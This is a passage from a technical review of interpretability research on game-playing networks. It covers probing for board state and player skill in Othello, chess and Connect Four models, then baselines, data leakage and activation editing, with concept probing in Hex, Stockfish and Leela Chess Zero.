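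The third summary describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. It shows which squares are occupied, so nearly all the decoder's errors are about colour. If 46% of squares are empty and the decoder gets 64% of the discs right, its accuracy should be about 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or 0.81, which is close to the measured 0.80. The remaining gap to perfect accuracy comes from the flips.

The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves and the rules determine every disc. The move list doesn't mark passes, but a program that replays the game can infer them because a player passes only when no legal move is available.

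Garg then trained new probes on the activations. The linear probe for black, white and empty had an accuracy of 0.745, and the nonlinear one reached 0.892. A linear probe for mine, theirs and empty reached 0.986, and its richest floor is slightly higher, at 0.81. The scores against the richest floors are

```
linear, black/white:     (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ −0.28
nonlinear, black/white:  (0.892 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈  0.46
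linear, mine/theirs:     (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈  0.93
```

With unrounded inputs, the paper gives −0.30, 0.45 and 0.92. The first value depends heavily on the choice of floor. The linear black/white probe recovers 33% of the headroom when the floor uses only the move number and position, which could be mistaken for evidence of a partial representation of the board.

### What is left of the 2022 and 2023 claims

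The 2023 claim needs almost no revision. A linear probe recovers 92% of what the flips add, and would recover about 98% if it matched the 99.6% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues reported for their probe.

In 2022, Li and colleagues had already concluded that linear probes did badly. Their best one reached 79.6%, more than six points above every linear probe on the random network, but the richest floor does equally well with a summary that leaves out flips. The lead over the random network is therefore not evidence that the activations contained colour information in linear form. The floor also shows that the random network was too easy a comparison, because even the two-layer probes on it never exceeded 74.6%.

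Their main evidence was the nonlinear probe, and the 45% is misleadingly low for it. Garg trained each square's probe on about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original work, and calls the resulting scores lower bounds. The original probe was 98.3% accurate, so the formula gives (0.983 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 0.91. The two test sets differ, but "empty" was the right answer about equally often in both, so the comparison should be roughly fair. The difference between 45% and 91% is probably due more to the probes' training than to the network.

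A negative U is also weak evidence that a network lacks the information being probed for. Linear probes on the same network, one layer apart, scored −0.30 for black/white and 0.92 for mine/theirs. The re-scoring doesn't test whether the network uses the board either, so the evidence for that still comes from the editing experiments.

The floor depends on which features the researcher allows. A summary that counted later moves in line with each disc would predict some flips and raise the floor. One that replayed the whole game would raise it to 1 and leave no headroom. No single set of features is correct, but leaving out flips makes sense for Othello because the dispute is about whether the network computes them. Garg recommends fixing the comparison before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several nested floors when no single one is obvious.

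Two further limits affect the numbers. The floor decoders learned from all squares together, while each probe learned from one square, so the decoders had far more training cases. The floors also come from random games. Human players favour some squares and avoid others, so the probes on the championship network would need separate floors.

### Adding the activations to the floor

Subtracting a floor can understate how much a network's activations reveal about the board. If the activations recorded only which discs had flipped an odd number of times, a probe on them would predict colours poorly and might score below the floor. Yet that record, combined with a list of who placed each disc, would be enough to reconstruct the whole board.

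*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) handles this case by training one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then taking the difference between their results. This measures what the activations add to the baseline, without penalizing them for lacking information the baseline already has. In ELMo, the plain comparison put the part-of-speech information beyond the basic word vectors at 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from the second layer losing information that the word vectors already supplied.

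Garg ran the same test on Othello, with the richest move summary as the baseline and linear probes throughout:

| Linear probe on | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move summary | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |

The activations add nothing to the black/white probe and 18 points to the mine/theirs probe. This rules out a record of flips in the activations that a linear probe could combine with the moves to predict black/white better. The floor of 0.80 came from decision trees, which can combine features in ways a linear probe can't, but the black/white probe also scores below the linear floor of 0.76.

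Conditional probing has no ceiling, however, and the paper's main experiment shows why one is useful. Small transformers received the results of 32 studies and estimated the effect behind them all, which required inferring how much the true effect varied between studies. Garg probed for the total weight the studies deserved, then switched to noisier studies. The gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the noisier studies revealed less. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the probe with the activations recovered about 95% of it both times. Without the headroom for comparison, the smaller gain could have looked like a worse representation.

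### Choosing what to test on

The headroom also depends on the test data, and it can be very small for probes about people. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a language model. Success would count as awareness of another agent in the sense used for probes. But a classifier that Garg trained only on the wording of the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98, and the best published probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98. With so little headroom, small differences in score change U a lot. The education probe scores about one point below its floor and gets a U of −0.24, while the gender probe scores about two points above its floor and gets 0.27.

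Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so it isn't surprising that the wording revealed the attribute. The accuracies therefore don't establish whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users. The same problem appears in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), where word counts alone recovered the test prompts' labels with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance.

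A different test set can give probes more room to beat the baseline. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, a classifier that uses only the wording reaches 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy. When Garg trained this classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, which is much better evidence that they detect something other than wording.

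A probe's accuracy can be inflated when the test set is too close to the training set. Each Othello game supplies up to 60 positions, and neighbouring positions share most of their discs. If the position after move 30 is in the training set and the one after move 31 is in the test set, a probe with enough parameters can do well by recognising the game. Garg avoided this by keeping all positions from a game on the same side of the split. Li and colleagues split the pairs of activation and label at random and don't mention grouping them by game.

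This leakage probably explains little of their result. A random network's activations also identify the game, so the leak should have helped the probes on that network too, but their accuracy stayed below 75%. Nanda and colleagues tested the same type of nonlinear probe on 1,000 held-out games and reported 98.7% accuracy.

Leakage can also push a score down. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) contains pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. Under a random split, many test examples had their partner in the training set, and the probe tended to give them the partner's label. Its accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, compared with 0.56 when both members of each pair were on the same side of the split. Mine/yours labels in Othello could cause a similar problem, because almost every disc changes its label from one move to the next.

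*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes both errors in an earlier version of its own experiments. One probe learned from the difference between two replies, and the data contained every difference twice, once with its sign reversed. A random split put many of these reversed copies in the test set, and the probe's design guaranteed the right answer on a copy if it had fitted the original. This probe scored 84.5%. Another probe judged single replies, 74% of which had their partner in the training set, and scored 21.75%. The paper's remedy is to split the data by the unit that generated the examples and check that no unit appears in both the training and test sets.

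The unit to hold out for testing is the whole game for a board game, and usually the scenario for a language model reading about several agents, since researchers often write many prompts around one situation. A probe for collusion between agents, for example, may score well on a random split because it has seen other prompts from the same scenario, and that score can overstate its reliability in a new scenario. Holding out whole scenarios is a fairer test, although the result will be noisy if there are only a few.

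## Chess: the pieces on the board and the strength of the players

In chess, researchers can probe a model for the strength of the players as well as the position of the pieces. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used a transformer's move predictions to test whether it tracked the board, without training a probe. They wrote each move as two squares, such as f1b5, so they could give the model a game followed by "f1" and check whether the piece on f1 could legally move to the square the model predicted next. After training on 200,000 games, the model chose a legal square 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% of the time for other movable pieces. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) has since turned the task into a benchmark of 10 million games for comparing architectures.

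### A board recovered from game text

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, asked whether a network trained on human games can form an editable internal representation of the board. The Othello results on human games had been weak, and he suspected that the network trained on championship games had seen too few of them. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million chess games from Lichess to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, and the 16-layer model scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

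This notation names the piece that moved and the square it reached, but usually not the square it left. "Nf3" means a knight moved to f3, and a reader has to know where the knights were to work out which square it left.

For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 answers: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves, which has the same effect as labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours". The best layer of each network gave these results on 10,000 held-out games:

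| Network | Squares correct | Strength class correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Per-square accuracy makes the random networks look better than they are, because at least half the board is always empty. Karvonen did not compute a baseline like the one Garg used for Othello. A natural one would record the last piece to land on each square and ignore departures, so it would still show pieces on squares they had left. The trained networks would probably beat it easily, but the margin is unknown without running it. As with Othello, accuracy on whole boards is lower than accuracy per square. If errors were independent, 99.1% accuracy per square would mean about 56% of boards were entirely right.

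To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen deleted a piece from it. He picked the piece that the model was going to move, say a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal without the deleted piece. For the 16-layer network, the deletion raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%.

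The edit seems to remove the pawn from something like a board, not just discourage moves by that pawn. After the edit, 14.6% of the sampled moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one. So at least 6.6% of the moves, such as a queen moving to c2, were legal only because the pawn was gone. Discouraging the pawn's own moves would not produce these. However, the edit also made the probe's readings of the other pawns less clear.

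Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained 24 chess transformers, some on the same Lichess games, and tested whether an opponent playing only legal moves could provoke illegal ones. If a model relied on the board that a probe decodes, an opponent that made this board as wrong as possible should cause many illegal moves. Against the Lichess model trained in the usual way, this opponent succeeded in about 6% of games, compared with 10.7% for random legal moves and about 39% for an opponent that looked directly for moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. When the probe-based attack did work, the model's move was usually illegal on the probed board too.

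The findings may disagree because the researchers examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, just before the network makes its prediction. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer network. After edits to the fifth layer, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board, compared with only 42.5% after edits to the last layer and 41.0% with no edit. Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that the network's representation of the board has little effect on its predictions by the last layer, and Karvonen's suggest that it does affect them in the middle layers.

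In Balogh and Jelasity's other result, which is harder to explain away, the most direct attack forced an illegal move in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each side. Whatever board the Lichess model computes, it doesn't reliably keep the model's moves legal in positions unlike those in human games. The championship Othello network had the same weakness.

### Estimating a player's strength

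Karvonen's networks learned from games played by people of very different abilities. Weak and strong players often choose different moves, so estimating a player's strength should help a network predict the next move. The game text doesn't include the players' Elo ratings, the standard numerical measure of chess strength, but Lichess publishes them, so Karvonen could use them as labels.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a random network. Most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor predictor could not be wrong by much. He then tried the easier task of classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. Probes were about 90% accurate on the trained networks and about 70% accurate on the random ones, as shown in the table above.

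By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. The probe therefore had to separate two clearly different groups, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would classify the players in between, who supplied most of the games.

This is an early case of a probe finding information about another agent, since a rating describes the ability of the person choosing the moves. This kind of awareness is limited, and the probe doesn't show that the network represents what the player is planning or has overlooked.

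Simpler cues could account for some of the skill probe's accuracy. Beginners and experts may favour different openings, and a network could link certain sequences of moves to certain ratings without evaluating how good any move was. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) sorts games by skill in roughly this way. It trains a separate n-gram model, which predicts a move from the few before it, on games from each skill group, and assigns a game to the group whose model gives its moves the highest probability. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes earlier work that predicted ratings from features of the moves in a single game, and other work that measured how far a player's moves fell short of the best ones. A classifier trained on cues like these would provide the baseline that the skill probe needs. As with Othello, the random network is only a weak substitute.

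The probe's estimate of player skill can be crude. In one test, Karvonen ran the probe on 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. This makes sense if random moves look like terrible play, but it would also happen if the probe responded to any unusual sequence.

The networks do seem to use something related to skill. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 high-skill games, subtracted the average from 2,000 low-skill games, and added the resulting vector to the 16-layer network while it played Stockfish. These were its scores over 5,000 games:

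| Start of the game | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The last column is weak evidence, even though more than 98% of the moves stayed legal, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much more informative. According to Karvonen, the network predicts the moves of a weak player after a random opening, and the vector restores some of the network's existing ability. The small gain from the normal start is consistent with this explanation, because a normal start gives less indication that the player is weak.

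A reader of Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, suggested that random openings might push every contest towards an even score. Karvonen tested this by playing two strengths of Stockfish against each other. The stronger one scored 81.2% both from a normal start and after 20 random moves, so the network's collapse was not a general effect of random openings. Exactly what the vector represents is still unclear, because it contains every average difference between strong and weak players' games, including their choice of openings.

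### Networks that are told the rating

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts the move a person would make, given the current board and both players' ratings. A probe that recovered the ratings from the model's activations would show almost nothing, since they can already be read from the input. It would be more useful to study how the ratings change the rest of the computation.

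A convolutional network first turns the board into a set of features, and two transformer blocks then process them. Each player's rating falls into one of 11 categories with its own learned vector. These vectors enter the attention blocks through the queries, which help determine where each head attends:

```
Q' = Q + [e_player, e_opponent] W
```

Q contains the queries computed from the board, and W is a learned matrix. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%.

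Tang and colleagues also gave uneven games extra weight in training, because most online games are between players of similar strength. This similarity limits what Karvonen's skill probe shows, since a probe can predict White's rating partly from Black's mistakes. A set of uneven games would test whether the network represents each player's skill separately.

Because the rating is a setting, researchers can hold the board fixed and study what happens inside the network when it imitates a weaker player. The network might stop representing the facts a good move depends on, or it might represent them and still choose badly. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting and switches to the best move at some higher one. They found more than a million such positions.

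They trained linear probes for 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, such as whether the opponent attacks the piece on e5 more often than its owner defends it, or whether a knight is pinned to its king. Each probe covered one fact at one of 11 skill settings and one of two transformer blocks. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical fact, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across the skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% when tested at the lowest, so the facts were encoded in much the same way at every level.

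The architecture makes this stability less surprising. The convolutional network computes the board features before the rating enters, and the residual stream carries them forward. All 172 facts also follow from the current board, which is part of the input. Jiao and colleagues compared probe accuracy across skill settings, but not against probes on the raw board or an untrained network. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of this knowledge comes from training, although that matters less for a comparison between settings.

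Their next experiment tested whether the low-skill activations contain enough information to choose better moves. They froze everything except the output layer, the linear map from the final activations to moves, and retrained that layer to give the best move. At ratings below 1200, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest skill setting, accuracy in that band was still 80.0%. The second result is more convincing because the layer had never been trained on low-skill activations.

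Both figures probably overstate how much one output layer could recover. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each of 71 facts, using only positions where the best move dealt with that fact. A layer trained on positions with a poorly defended enemy piece on e5 can learn that capturing on e5 is usually right, which in effect gives it a hint about the solution. This may be why, on positions chosen for other facts, the layers did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings.

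They got a smaller improvement without retraining Maia-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary, and amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant fact. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features, so the improvement depended on choosing the right ones. Average probe accuracy changed by less than one point. This method also requires knowing which fact matters.

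So at low skill settings, the network still encodes simple facts about the board but makes less use of them. That may not hold for judgements that depend on what happens several moves later. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for a few concepts in an earlier study, Stockfish's overall assessment of a position became easier to decode as the skill setting rose. Simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, were about equally easy to decode at every setting. Nearly all of the 172 facts that Jiao and colleagues later tested are of this simpler kind, and they leave planning to future work. Research on look-ahead in the engine Leela Chess Zero addresses planning more directly.

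The next model, Maia-3, uses a transformer for the whole board and receives the ratings at the start. The ratings could therefore affect the board features, which they could not do in Maia-2's convolutional stage. According to *Chessformer* (2026), Maia-3 represents each rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for very strong play.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies where computation happens in this model. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the raw score of a chosen move. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of their effects. For forks that attack the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose, with the largest shift for knights. One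 early head contributed about the same amount throughout, while some later heads contributed much more at high ratings. Blunders also shifted deeper even as they became less likely, so growing confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift. These results show that the rating changes which heads affect a move, but not whether simple facts about the board stay equally decodable in Maia-3.

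### The values behind Connect Four moves

A player's rating summarises their ability in one number. In *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for the value a player gave to each available move, which is more detailed than a rating. They used Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row.

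Two kinds of program each generated a million games. One used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-term reward of each move. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations (100 per move here) and estimates how often each column leads to a win. Chen and colleagues recorded the seven values before each move but gave the transformers only the moves, written either as columns or as the exact coordinates of each disc. They trained 12 transformers, three for each combination of program and notation.

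The probes then predicted all seven values from the activations at one layer. These are the mean squared errors, where lower is better:

| Player | Input | Linear, layer 1 | Linear, best layer | Nonlinear, layer 1 | Nonlinear, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Coordinates | 0.0419 | 0.0269 | 0.0411 | 0.0189 |
| Tree search | Columns | 0.0420 | 0.0261 | 0.0416 | 0.0195 |
| Q-learning | Coordinates | 528.6 | 466.1 | 514.0 | 327.2 |
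| Q-learning | Columns | 496.2 | 461.4 | 493.5 | 340.8 |

The two kinds of player use different scales, so the probes' errors can't be compared between them. Both input formats worked about equally well, and nonlinear probes did better than linear ones throughout. For the search players, the best nonlinear probe had a typical error of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.20 at the first layer.

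Chen and colleagues compared the probes with others trained on random vectors, whose error was about 1.41 for the search players. This baseline is far too weak, because the values lie between 0 and 1 and always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The probes' improvement from the first layer to the later ones is better evidence that the transformers compute something relevant.

They also checked whether the probe gave its highest value to the player's best move. For the search players, the error was lowest at the first layer, where it was 3.46% for both input formats and both kinds of probe. Most likely, these probes picked the same column every time, and that column was nearly always the one recorded as best. The error rose to as much as 9.6% in deeper layers, even though the probes predicted the values themselves more accurately there. The best-move error was also lowest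 at the first layer for the Q-learning players. This measure therefore gives little support to the claim that the transformers represent the players' preferences.

Even the improvement in predicted values has a simpler explanation. The values depend heavily on the board, so a probe could predict them fairly well from a transformer that represents who is winning but nothing specific to the player. Some values are even easier to predict, because a full column always has a value of 0 and counting the moves in a column shows whether it is full. A better test would use players who value the same position differently and check whether the probe's predictions match the right player's values. The Q-learning games came from nine separately trained pairs, which could have made such a test possible, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't edit the activations, so it doesn't show whether the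 transformers use the values.

### Two ways to edit a chess board

Researchers who edit activations can take the direction of the edit from probe weights or from sparse autoencoder features. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared the two in a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million Lichess games, and reported success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for autoencoder features.

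Their basic edit was close to Karvonen's. They took the square the model ranked highest as its next token and subtracted the direction for the piece on it. In the first method, this direction came from a linear probe trained on the residual stream. In the second, they trained autoencoders that rewrote each vector of 768 numbers using a dictionary of 12,288 features. They then trained a linear probe on those features and converted its weights back into a direction in the residual stream. They also tried the average difference in features between positions with and without the piece.

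"Success" here is not the share of edits that worked. It is the average probability that the model gave to next tokens that form part of a legal move on the edited board:

```
success = Σ y_v   over every token v that fits a legal move on the edited board
```

y_v is the model's probability for token v. An edit after which the model put 70% of its probability on legal tokens would count as 0.7, not as a success or a failure.

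On this measure, the model scored 41.0% without any edit, because it typically gave about 60% of its probability to its top move, which removing the piece made illegal, and most of the rest to moves that were still legal. The autoencoder edits also scored about 41%, a statistically detectable but negligible improvement, so they hardly worked. The linear probe closed about four fifths of the gap between 41% and 100%.

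A random vector of the same length as the probe's left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the vector's length does not explain the result. Suppressing the favourite square could explain part of it, as in Karvonen's experiment, but one example suggests something closer to an edit of the board. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. Davis and colleagues edited only Black's pawns, moving them so that the e4 pawn was blocked and had nothing to capture. The model then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

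Different move sequences that led to the same board also produced more similar activations than unrelated positions did, especially in deep layers. This is consistent with the network representing the board internally, but such sequences often contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that only kept a list of the moves would also show some similarity.

Sparse autoencoders may still work for some kinds of edit despite this comparison. Davis and colleagues' autoencoders had lost much of the information about the board, since the best probe on their features did no better than a linear probe on the third layer of the original network. Jiao and colleagues improved Maia-2's moves with autoencoder features, but they were strengthening the influence of true information, which may be easier than replacing it with false information. How much board information an autoencoder preserves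 depends on how it is trained, and researchers can measure this by checking its features against known properties of the board.

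## Hex and chess engines: testing whether the network uses a decoded concept

A network can encode a fact without making full use of it, as Jiao and colleagues found with Maia-2 at low skill settings. In Othello, researchers could test whether a network used the facts it encoded by editing the board, because changing one disc changes the legal moves in a known way. It is less clear what should change when researchers edit a strategic concept, such as whether a group of pieces is safely connected. Studies of Hex and chess engines have therefore relied on other tests, including positions with only one winning reply and networks retrained without the concept.

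### A Hex bridge, probed and played

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studies an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore continuations. Training pushes the network's suggestions towards the moves the search explored most. The agent's network is a plain feed-forward one, not a transformer.

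Hex players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, which is 9×9 in this study. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom, and White wins by connecting the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board.

The bridge is the simplest of the nine concepts in the study. Two black pieces form a bridge if they don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If White plays in one of these cells, Black can connect the pieces by playing in the other, so White can't separate them.

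To probe for a concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. For the bridge, they placed its two pieces at various points on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. The negative examples had similar pieces, but the bridge pieces were scattered. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of board apart.

As a control, they kept the labels but moved the contents of every cell to another cell, using the same shuffle for every board, and trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards. Selectivity is again the difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes. A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well with or without a fixed shuffle, since it could rearrange its weights to match. Positive selectivity therefore suggests that the network's layers respond to the real layout. However, the shuffled boards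 are also unlike anything the network saw in training, which may lower the control accuracy for other reasons.

The behavioural test uses a position that Black wins only by completing the bridge. Lovering and colleagues connected the bridge to Black's two edges and extended White's chain up to the gap. White then plays at A. Black wins by replying at B, and any other reply lets White through. The researchers made 100 such boards for each concept.

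By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. It still wasted a move on a dead cell in 25% of the tests, and the probes for dead cells were weaker too. These wasted moves may not mean that the agent lacks the concept, since a wasted move doesn't change the outcome of a game that is already decided.

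Lovering and colleagues repeated both tests at 21 points in training. The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through, with the search ahead of the network's own suggestions. It played the bridge reliably from about 60% of the way through. Probe accuracy generally began to improve after behaviour did, and both levelled off near the end. Probably the search finds the winning reply by trying moves, and the network later learns to suggest it directly.

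This order means the full agent can pass a test before its network encodes the concept. Only the moves the network suggests without search can help show whether it uses the concept, and even they aren't conclusive. Lovering and colleagues point out that every test of a connecting concept could be read as "stop the chain that is about to win", which doesn't require recognising a bridge. They also didn't check whether the agent fails on the same boards as the probe, and they don't claim a causal link.

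Probes did best in the final layers when using the concept would win at once, and in the middle layers when it would only help later. One would expect this if immediately useful concepts feed into the choice of move, but the final layers may do better only because a winning connection spans more of the board and takes more layers to compute.

### What a concept is worth to Stockfish

In games, researchers can also measure how much a program uses a concept by removing the concept and seeing how much worse the program plays. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) did this with the chess engine Stockfish 15.1 in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores positions with a small, shallow network, which is not a transformer either.

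Their method is related to amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues repeatedly erased a property from a language model's activations. This erasure removes only linearly encoded information, so later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what is left.

Pálsson and Björnsson removed the concept from the training data instead. For the bishop pair, meaning that exactly one player has two bishops, the procedure is:

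1. Train a network on all the positions and train a probe for the bishop pair on its activations.
2. Discard every training position in which exactly one player has the bishop pair, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the new network and record how far its accuracy falls.
4. Play the two networks against each other and convert the result into Elo points.

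The drop in step 3 is a probe-based estimate of the concept's importance, and step 4 measures importance without a probe. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the regular one:

| Positions removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has the bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
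| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson included the last concept because it should be useless, and removing it made no significant difference.

Probe accuracy on the regular network predicted this ranking poorly. It was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the first led to a drop of about twice as many points. This is probably because both can be worked out by counting pieces, which any network that processes the board has to track. The probe's accuracy would then depend on how easy the count is to extract, not on how the network uses it.

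Across the six concepts, these were the correlations between Elo loss and three probe-based measures:

| Measure | Linear probe | Decision trees | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the regular network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Gain over an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drop after removing the concept from training | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The drop after removal did best with every kind of probe, while subtracting the untrained network's score didn't help. But this ranking of the measures is tentative because it rests on only six concepts. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation from six points is about −0.2 to 0.97 when the correlation is 0.73, and about 0.4 to 0.99 when it is 0.92. The contrast between bishops and knights is firmer evidence, since it rests on thousands of games.

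Linear probes can also miss information that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess board into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the board from them. It learned to do this almost perfectly, so the numbers must have contained the position of White's queen. But as training went on, a linear probe on the numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen. A neural network probe followed the true trend more closely.

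The Elo loss measures how much weaker a network plays when it is trained without the discarded positions, which is related to the concept's importance but not identical to it. Discarding positions also removes everything else the network could have learned from them, and it doesn't leave the network neutral about the concept. The network trained without one-sided knight pairs overvalued the second knight, while the one trained without one-sided bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop.

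### Leela's follow-up move

Retraining shows that a concept matters to the result, but not where the network uses it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) get closer to the mechanism in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. The version they studied uses a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. They ran the network without the engine's search, so it had to choose a move in a single forward pass.

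Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela's network looks beyond the next move. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move to h4 while it is still choosing the knight's move. The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. Each has a single best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

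Their probe predicts the square on which the follow-up move lands. It compares the activation at each candidate square y with the activation at the square where the first move lands:

```
P(follow-up lands on y) = softmax_y( (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c )
```

Here h_y and h_1 are the two activations, and U, V and c are the probe's learned parameters. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. As in Othello, random weights are an easy baseline to beat. The weaker version of Leela would be a better baseline, because it receives the same board but fails these puzzles.

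The causal evidence comes from activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activation at one square and one layer with the activation from the altered board. At layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a deliberately strict comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the two where the player's moves land. This effect averaged only 0.55.

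One route by which the information reaches the decision is an attention head in layer 12, which often carries information from the follow-up square to the square of the first move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all the others together. In the example, the network is less likely to play the knight to g6 if that square can't receive information from h4.

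Such a line also includes the opponent's reply, but patching the reply's square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make the first move look any worse. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes can nevertheless decode the opponent's moves with high accuracy. The network may use this information less directly, but the results so far establish only that it is present. It is also a limited kind of awareness of another agent, because the decoded reply is the best one in the position, whoever the opponent is.

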